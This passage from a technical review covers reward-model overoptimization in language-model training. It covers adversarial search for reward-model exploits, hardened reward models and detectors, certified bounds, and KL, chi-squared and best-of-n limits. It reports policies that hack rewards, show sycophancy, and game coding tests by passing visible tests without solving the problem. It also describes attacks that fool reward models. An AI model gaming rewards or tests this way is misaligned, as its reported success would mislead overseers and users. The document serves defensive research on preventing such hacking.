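minus a KL penalty, so it gains by scoring high and by looking genuine. The auditor keeps training on the hacker's latest outputs and on earlier ones that it had missed, which helps it remember old tricks.

The auditor needs examples of exploits, and not every high-scoring answer is one. Beigi and colleagues rate each hacker answer by

(1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is the cosine similarity between two directions in feature space, from the rejected answer to the hacker's and from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, G is 2. With C = 0.2 the rating is 1.6, and the hacker's answer is a good example of an exploit. With C = 1 the rating is zero. The method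 can therefore miss an answer that only exaggerates what people liked, and Beigi and colleagues list failures aligned with the preference direction among its limits.

Finally, they freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on r · A^γ, with γ equal to 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average A keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit with the average A keeps 4%. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests without solving the programming problem.

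| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Frozen auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share, a weakness one would expect from its objective. The third and fourth rows use the same hacker data, so the remaining difference comes from how the method uses it.

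They argue that a frozen auditor is safe because ordinary policy training is milder than the hacker's attack. But for positive rewards, ranking answers by r · A^γ is the same as ranking them by log r + γ · log A, so the final policy also gains by looking genuine. Any mildness must therefore come from a shorter or more constrained search. The auditor still missed 5% to 9% of exploits in one test. (An average AUROC of 0.82 reported elsewhere is too low for those error rates, so the two results must come from different test sets.) Its AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when code gaming was involved in just the training exploits or just the test exploits.

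### Hardening against one attack at a time

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for a reward model's failures by using the model itself to steer text generation token by token. It searches for bad answers with high scores by starting from a policy trained on reversed preferences and choosing, among its likely next tokens, those that raise the reward. It searches for good answers with low scores by starting from a well-trained policy and choosing tokens that lower the reward. Adv-RM has no counterpart to this second search, which matters because a reward model retrained only on bad answers with high scores may learn to score anything unusual too low. Retraining on both kinds of answer made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary answers.

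Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the broadest test of whether such gains carry over, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They edited rejected answers until a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored them above the preferred ones. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred answers and counted how often the score rose. Their strongest defence combined training against several attacks. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets (a failed attack counts as 512).

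| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters and words | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Hardening helped least against the plausible swaps, which produce the most readable text and so the text that looks most like what a policy would write. For both reward models and search engines' ranking models, training against edits often did little against inserted sentences, and vice versa. Size was not a substitute for hardening, since among three reward models from one family, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than the one with 8 billion.

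Policies with 8 billion parameters trained on a hardened reward model won 46% of comparisons against policies trained on an ordinary one and lost 39% to 43%. They also diverged less per token from the reference policy, so some of the advantage may come from weaker optimization.

### Detectors trained on outliers

For image detectors, out-of-distribution images serve as the equivalent of labelled failures. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its predicted probabilities evenly across the classes on these images. Adversarial training does the same, but first alters each image to make the classifier as confident as possible.

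The success of outlier exposure depends heavily on the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their foreign datasets but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the training outliers. The method also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in changed conditions. *RODEO* (2025) proposes that useful outliers must be varied, close to the familiar images, and still clearly different from them in content. For reward models, the third condition rules out using unusual but good answers as outliers.

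Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, fit a normal distribution to the features of familiar images and sample very unlikely points from it as artificial outliers. They then train the network so that small disturbances to the features die away. To test the detector, they attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. At telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images under attack, their detector had an AUROC of 80.1%, against 37.8% for the best earlier method. None of the other detectors they compared beat guessing at that attack strength on the datasets they plotted. A better attack than the ones they used could lower the 80.1%.

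### Guaranteed bounds on confidence

Certified detection does not depend on a particular attacker, because it computes a limit on the network's output that no attack within a given budget can exceed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation. If each pixel value x may change by up to ε, it lies between x − ε and x + ε. The method passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, its value lies between 2 · 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 · 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and the next layer receives that interval.

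At the last layer, the intervals limit how far any class's output can exceed another's. If no output can lead another by more than m, and there are K classes, the confidence is at most

1/(1 + (K − 1) · e^(−m)).

With ten classes and m = 1, no permitted change to the image can raise the confidence above 23%. Training then lowers this upper bound for a large set of out-of-distribution images.

The method treats the intervals as independent, which makes the bounds loose. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness builds up over many layers, so the method works only with fairly shallow networks. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that must detect CIFAR-100 images, where only the CIFAR-100 images are changed, by up to 0.01 per pixel.

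| Training | Classification accuracy | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on outliers | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Certified training on 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| Certified training on all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

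The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For adversarial training, it could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. For full certified training, it is known almost exactly but is barely better than guessing. Ordinary detection is also more than 20 points worse than with outlier exposure. Results are much better on easier tasks, such as telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, where a house-number classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% under changes of up to 0.03.

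A certified region of 0.01 per pixel covers only changes that are hardly visible, and it is less than a third of the usual budget of 8/255. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that certified detectors still cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at the larger budget.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid most of the loss in ordinary performance by splitting the work. A small certified network estimates the probability g that an image is familiar, and a separate classifier of any size estimates the class probabilities p. The combined prediction for each class is

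g · p + (1 − g)/K.

If g is certified not to exceed 0.2 near an out-of-distribution image, then with ten classes the confidence there cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attack completely fools the large classifier. A reward model could likewise use a certified gate to pull the scores of unfamiliar answers towards a low default.

Choosing what to certify is difficult because each certificate covers only small changes to one given input. For text, the equivalent might cover all rewordings of one known bad answer, but a policy could still write a different bad answer.

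### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker can also leave a classifier's answer alone and lower only its uncertainty, so that a system accepts an input it should have passed to a person. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that ordinary adversarial training already gives some protection. Suppose that a fraction z of the images with certain features belong to class A, and that an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β in either direction. Ordinary training leads to a prediction of z. Adversarial training minimizes

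−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β),

and the best prediction is α = z − β(2z − 1). With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, it falls from 0.9 to 0.74, and the entropy, their measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. An attacker who wants the network to look certain has further to go. They tested 23 published robust image classifiers with attacks in both directions and report that the results support the theory.

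This is only partly encouraging for reward learning. The entropy of a single network's predictions mainly reflects how mixed the labels are for similar inputs, while an uncertainty penalty is supposed to measure uncertainty due to limited training data. Ledda and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied attacks on the second kind.

### Fresh labels during policy training

Developers can also find a reward model's failures by training the policy against it, without an artificial attacker. They train the policy, collect new comparisons of its current outputs, retrain the reward model, and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

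In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided each round's policy started again from the original model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but part of that advantage came from having four times as much data. Two variants kept the dataset at its original size, one by using only the newest comparisons and the other by sampling from every round, and both also prevented the collapse. Comparisons of the optimized policy's outputs are therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original policy's outputs.

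Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. The reward model's score distribution drifted away from the gold model's again at high KL divergence, as expected once the policy had left the newly labelled region. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one.

Restarting the policy also mattered, because new labels can repair a reward model more easily than a policy that has already exploited it. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized early and never recovered, because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to change much. Wolf and colleagues got better results by starting from a blend of old and new weights, but this did not fix the worst runs.

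### What a failed attack proves

Adv-RM stops when its attack stops working, which could mean that the reward model is robust or that the attacker is weak. Even if the attack failed on all 128 prompts, the same attacker's true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A different attacker could do far better, for instance one that searches for errors the reward models share, which Adv-RM never looks for.

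When Tamber and colleagues cut the number of variants their main attack could try from about 131,000 (256 at each of 512 steps) to about 8,000, a hardened search-engine model appeared much more robust than it was. Training a policy can easily involve more queries than either search.

An attack can also fail for technical reasons. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some networks' outputs are completely flat around an out-of-distribution image, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. To avoid overstating robustness, they had to restart the attack repeatedly and use images that had fooled other networks. Meinke and colleagues later broke two published defences with better adapted attacks. Tramèr's reduction can be used to check a robustness claim without a new attack, but only for inputs close to a correctly labelled one.

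A failed attack is more informative if the attacker first succeeds against an undefended model, knows how the defence works, and gets at least as many queries as the policy will. The attack on Adv-RM's hardened models clearly meets the first condition. Its search also ran for 12 hours, as long as ordinary policy training on the same number of GPUs. But the hardened reward models kept training stable for only two or three times as long, so it still could not safely continue indefinitely.

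### Failures that raters miss

The loop also depends on accurate labels. When Adv-RM attacked the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, people preferred the ordinary answer in 83% of pairs, but Llama 405B did so consistently in only 24%. If Llama had supplied the labels, most of these failures would have entered the new training data as ties or good answers, or not at all. Anyone who reads far enough will notice gibberish in the middle of an essay, but people might miss a subtle error in a long proof.

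Adv-RM needs no raters because it assumes that the adversarial answer is worse. That assumption was right 99% of the time in the synthetic setting, but on the two Nemotron models, people judged only 83% and 79% of the adversarial answers to be worse than the ordinary ones. Labelling the rest as rejected teaches the reward model to penalize acceptable answers for being unusual. Pathmanathan and Huang also infer the label from how they generated the answer, though they suggest that developers could collect human preferences on the failures their method finds.

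If raters are fooled in the same way as the reward model, retraining reinforces the error. If 70% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a cautious true one, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the false answer's score above the true one's by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, and more labels only make this estimate more precise. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the false answer's odds against the true one by about 4,800. Retrained ensemble members would agree on the score, and a detector trained on the same labels would learn to accept the answer. Wolf and colleagues' experiments cannot show this problem because their gold model both supplies the labels and defines the true reward.

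## Limiting how hard the policy optimizes

Even after hardening, the reward model and detector will both fail on some of the same outputs, so developers also limit how strongly the policy optimizes against them. They can draw few samples, stop training early, or change the objective so that no output becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy. At the same KL divergence from that policy, some of these limits protect against rare failures far better than others.

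### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Suppose that each output does some amount of harm, possibly zero, and that the reward model ignores it. The output that best-of-n selects can't do more harm than all n candidates combined, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single output sampled from the reference policy, however wrong the scores are.

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Each of those outputs becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, or 10 times for q = 0.1. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results.

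If scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% of the reference policy's samples averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-100 averages 2.51. Both can multiply the reference policy's expected harm by at most 100. But the KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.6 nats for the quantilizer and at most 3.6 for best-of-100, so KL divergence alone does not determine this bound.

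The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy's expected cost is low. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for an agent that learns from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures in the reward, but probably won't overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption has less support when a language model replaces the teacher, since the silent-teacher experiment suggests that a base model can give simple, unhelpful behaviour a higher probability than people would.

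MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the possible increase in expected cost compounds with each step. A policy that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Quantilizers also give up most of the value of rare excellent outputs. With q = 0.01, an answer that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts appears at most 1% of the time.

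### How large n can be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how best-of-n performs when the reward model is imperfect. Let r* be the true reward and let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. For any policy π, define

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where the average runs over the policy's own outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on those outputs satisfies

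E|r − r*| ≤ ε · √C(π).

For best-of-n, C(π) is at most n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.05, the average error is at most 0.2 for n = 16. At n = 400 the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

A small n has its own cost, because the candidates may not include a good answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a better policy π* by at most

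C(π*)/n + ε√n.

The best choice of n gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-n can do no better. The lowest shortfall any method can guarantee is proportional to ε. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. Best-of-n also achieves a shortfall proportional to ε if π* makes no single output much more likely than the reference policy does. In every case, the best n depends on C(π*) and ε, which developers don't know and which differ between prompts.

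### KL budgets and early stopping

A KL budget gives much weaker protection against rare failures. If failures have probability p under the reference policy and P under the trained one, the KL divergence is at least

P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to the budget gives the largest share of failures the budget allows. The table compares that share with the one under best-of-512, which moves the policy at most 5.2 nats, assuming a failure is selected whenever one is sampled.

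| Failures under the reference policy | Best-of-512 | Worst policy within 5.2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 43% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | 28% |

Making failures 100,000 times rarer cuts the worst case only from 64% to 28%, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of their rarity. The worst policy in the table is also plausible, because it maximizes average reward within the budget if all failures get one score and everything else gets a single lower score.

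Early stopping has no stronger guarantee than a KL penalty, since the two have the same effect in the idealized form of training. To stop near the peak of true reward, developers also need some way to measure it, such as fresh human ratings of the policy's current outputs. If they stop too early, they lose any real improvement that further training would have brought.

### Chi-squared regularization

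The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π₀ minus 1, or C(π) − 1 (some papers halve it), whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. A policy that produces only one in 1,000 of the reference policy's outputs has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999. Because C(π) limits the reward model's average error, a chi-squared penalty directly restrains how wrong the policy's score can be.

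With the halved version, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the largest factors by which the two penalties let a policy multiply an output's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the factor is about 1 + R/β with a chi-squared term and up to exp(R/β) with a KL penalty alone. Take R = 1 and β = 0.1, and suppose that joint failures score 1, have probability 1 in 10,000, and everything else scores 0. The chi-squared policy produces failures 0.11% of the time, and the KL policy produces them 69% of the time.

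The same β is milder for one penalty than for the other, so a fair test tunes β separately for each. Huang and colleagues give an example where this can be done. A safe output has probability ½ and reward ½. Two rare outputs each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. All other outputs have reward 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither rare output appears in the data, and the reward model may then rate the worthless one at 1 and the good one at 0.

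In that case, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 gives a policy that produces the safe output 97% of the time and the worthless one 3%, for an average true reward of 0.48. A KL penalty with the best β gives only 0.42. A lower β puts too much probability on the worthless output, and a higher one leaves too much on the outputs worth nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two penalties becomes much larger in less favourable examples. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is among the functions the reward model could have learned, which may not hold in practice.

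Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, drop that assumption and require only that the reward model's score correlates with true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If the correlation is ρ and gains are measured in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the unhalved divergence. This holds for any error that leaves the correlation at ρ, including errors that a whole ensemble shares, but the guarantee soon runs out. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed. A policy that picks at random from the top 30% of outputs has a guaranteed gain of 0.30 standard deviations. A policy that picks from the top 10%, only 2.3 nats from the reference policy, has no guaranteed gain at all. If true reward and score were jointly normal, its actual gain would be 1.4.

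In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with language models, using a penalty mattered far more than whether it was chi-squared or KL. They tuned each penalty and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

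What the penalty measures can matter more when an agent acts over many steps, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalized changes in the distribution of states and actions that the agent reaches. In a simulator of insulin treatment, penalties on individual action choices didn't improve on the reference policy's true reward of −72,600, but a chi-squared penalty on the distribution of states and actions produced a policy that scored −47,600.

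### Pessimism at inference time

Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training the policy. In the 2025 paper, Huang and colleagues draw n outputs and calculate the constant c for which the weights max(0, (r − c)/β) average 1. They then go through the outputs, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first accepted. This needs roughly R/β samples, compared with exp(R/β) for sampling from the best policy under a KL penalty.

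In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of optimization. Here β alone sets the strength, and a larger n only brings the results closer to the chi-squared policy. With the right β, the shortfall relative to π* is proportional to ε · √C(π*), which matches the best possible rate. For any fixed β, performance may peak early and then decline as n grows, but it stays above a lower bound that depends on β. Choosing the best β still requires knowing C(π*) and ε.

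The table shows percentage gains in accuracy over the untouched Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 samples (at most 8.0 nats for best-of-n).

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ARMO, 7B | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

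The difference between pessimism and best-of-n is large relative to the error margins only with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β for pessimism but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n, and a smaller n might have removed best-of-n's loss. They suggest that the methods perform so similarly because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

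*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared best-of-n with pessimism on maths and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n often overoptimized, while pessimism stopped improving early, even where the reward model was still reliable. The paper's method chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared for each prompt. The penalty is closer to chi-squared when many candidates score near the maximum, and closer to KL when high scores are rare. This method reached higher true reward than pessimism, without the decline seen in best-of-n. The choice of penalty relies on an estimate from the top few scores, which is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a rare high one is an excellent answer or a joint failure.

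### Catastrophic Goodhart

The bounds above assume that rewards, or at least their squared errors, are limited in size. Without such a limit, a small KL divergence may guarantee nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above t eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws such as 1/t³ have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

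A policy can add at least about 10 points to the average score by raising the probability of scores above t to 10/t, for any t, and otherwise behaving like the reference policy. The table shows this policy's KL divergence in nats for three distributions of scores.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Probability falls as 1/t³ | Probability falls as e^(−t) | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
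| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, extreme scores are common enough that making them slightly more common adds almost no KL divergence. As t grows, the same 10 points require fewer and fewer nats, and the same is true for any number larger than 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true reward has a light tail, so small a divergence can hardly change its average. The policy then has an enormous score but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

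This theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow without bound. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence, because a policy that already hacks occasionally can raise its score further by giving up quality and using the divergence this frees for more extreme hacks.

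Light-tailed errors behave very differently if they are independent of true reward. Write the score as r = r* + e. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights outputs by

exp(r/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β).

When r* and e are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of r*, so the policy's true reward is distributed exactly as if the policy had trained on true reward with the same β. For example, if r* and e are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, setting β = 0.5 raises the average true reward by 2 and the average error by 2, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. Half of that divergence comes from raising the error, but true reward keeps rising as β falls.

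The same contrast appears when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent and their tail is light enough, raising the threshold raises average true reward without limit. If their tail is much heavier than that of true reward, the average returns to the reference policy's. A quantilizer then still limits harm but provides no benefit.

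The error must be independent of the true reward. It is not enough for the error to have a light tail and average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error meets both weaker conditions, yet more than 99% of outputs scoring above 4 have a true reward between −1 and 1, so selecting harder does not find the outputs with the highest true reward.

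### Measuring the tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores were close to normally distributed, while the result for Starling was ambiguous. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were close to normal. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because policy training doesn't start from random tokens.

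Sampling reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses the reward model's gradient to choose token swaps, for 1,000 iterations on sequences of up to 133 tokens. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts, and had a log-probability of −1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but raise the average score by only about 0.02. If the scores had a heavy tail, the search should have found far higher scores or far more probable text.

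Such a search can miss some texts, and a fluent high-scoring text would take far fewer nats to reach than this one. The measurements are also of scores rather than errors, although heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too. If reward models' errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because the features that a policy exaggerates to raise its score also make its outputs worse.

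### What bounds and penalties do to the tails

Putting an upper limit on each output's score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose no output can score more than 5 points above the reference policy's average. To raise its average score by 2 points through hacking, a policy must hack at least 40% of the time, which is easy to notice. Ordinary overoptimization is still possible, because if the reference policy produces these failures with a probability of 1 in 10,000, hacking that often takes a KL divergence of 3.0 nats. The limit also removes any extra reward for answers that deserve more than the maximum. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

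Limiting the average score instead of each output's score makes the problem worse. A policy can then reach nearly the maximum with a few extreme hacks at almost no KL divergence, so training puts little pressure on it to improve its other outputs.

A penalty helps only if it grows with the error. Suppose scores have the 1/t³ tail from the table and a detector misses one overrated output in 1,000, regardless of the score. The missed outputs still have a 1/t³ tail, with each probability divided by 1,000. Gaining 10 points from scores above 1,000 now takes 0.22 nats instead of 0.15. The detector would remove the heavy tail only if its miss rate fell exponentially as scores rose.

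Disagreement in an ensemble grows with errors that the models don't share. If one of k reward models overrates an output by e and the others are right, the mean rises by e/k and the variance by e²(k − 1)/k². After subtracting λ times the variance, the error can raise the penalized reward by at most 1/(4λ(k − 1)), however large e is. For five models and λ = 0.5, that is 0.125 points. A variance penalty can give individual errors a light tail, but it does not change the tail of shared errors.

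### Does early caution make later hacking worse?

Developers often train models in stages. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious first stage led to more damage from reward hacking in the next. They first trained Qwen3-14B on a fixed set of preferences by direct preference optimization, with β at 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy on maths questions, using the average score from three small reward models as the reward, and measured true reward by the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

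The experiment does not isolate the effect of early caution, since β also sets the strength of the penalty in the second stage. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. The perfect rank correlation they stress between β and damage rests on only three values, which would fall into increasing order by chance one time in six.

The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the reward models' score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adds up the positive differences over training. The difference was negative most of the time and reached −3 million in the least cautious run, which suggests a starting value near zero. A run can therefore have a low damage figure simply because its accuracy started close to zero.

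The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that high β makes the policy's outputs less varied, but the entropies of the three policies were nearly identical, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that entropy rises with β. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

The study is therefore weak evidence that caution backfires. A simpler reason not to rely on a limit from an earlier stage is that each stage usually measures its limit from the policy it starts with, so the limits compound. Two stages that can each make an output 100 times as likely can together make it 10,000 times as likely.

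### Limiting compared with hardening

Suppose each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a joint failure, and selection always picks a joint failure if one is present. Best-of-512 then picks one about 5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 about 63%. If hardening the detector makes joint failures ten times rarer, about ten times as many samples can be drawn at the same risk, so best-of-5,120 also fails about 5% of the time.

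Whether those samples are worth having depends on how bad the failures are. Suppose ordinary outputs have independent, normally distributed quality and error, each with standard deviation 1, and a joint failure has a true reward of −20. The table gives the average true reward.

| Samples | Failures 1 in 10,000 | Failures 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.56 | 1.75 |
| 512 | 1.05 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 2.07 |
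| 10,000 | −11.6 | 0.56 |

Before hardening, a developer who uses 512 samples can gain about half a point without extra work by cutting the number of samples, n, to 100. Hardening the system and keeping n at 512 gains a full point but requires finding and labelling failures. The best n is much larger after hardening, so a developer who leaves it at 100 misses out on about a third of a point, but even the hardened system does badly at 10,000 samples.

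Hardening may help much less with a trained policy, because training can itself make the failures more likely. In the earlier example of idealized training, a failure that scored 2 points above everything else grew from 1 in 10,000 outputs to half of all outputs in 46 updates. If hardening first makes that failure ten times rarer, at 1 in 100,000, reaching half takes 58 updates, which is about a quarter longer. Any wait before the policy first samples the failure adds to the delay. Adv-RM's two rounds of hardening also mainly delayed the decline.

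The value of hardening therefore depends on the limit used with it. Under a KL penalty, failures that score 2 points above everything else make up most of the policy's outputs when β falls below 2/log(1/p), so making them ten times rarer lowers the safe β by only 20%. Under a chi-squared penalty, their share of outputs is at most p · (1 + R/β), so making them ten times rarer lets developers lower β about tenfold for the same risk.

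Limiting optimization is usually the better first step. It takes effect immediately, needs no examples of failures, and also covers errors that all reward models and raters share. It often sacrifices little quality, because the quality gained by best-of-n selection grows slowly with n, while the risk of selecting a rare failure grows almost in proportion to n. But a limit does little if failures are already common. If 1 in 100 samples is a failure, even best-of-8 picks one about 8% of the time.

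Hardening is then the better choice if raters can recognize the failures. It is also better when the outputs that developers want are rare under the reference policy, such as proofs that it finds once in 10,000 attempts, because a strict limit would exclude them along with the failures. Hardening is easier to justify if many training runs will use the same reward model.

Uncertainty penalties and limits on optimization combine well in theory, but there is little evidence on how much combining them helps. When Yu and colleagues combined their novelty penalty with chi-squared and other softer ways of selecting an answer, the results were about as stable as with the penalty alone. The penalty had already removed most of the decline on their main benchmark, so a further limit had little left to improve.

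Developers who use both hardening and a limit on optimization should set the limit after hardening. They can choose the limit by checking the outputs that the combined system selects, as Ma and Zhao do for surrogates. They should repeat the check after each change to the reward model, the detector or the policy.
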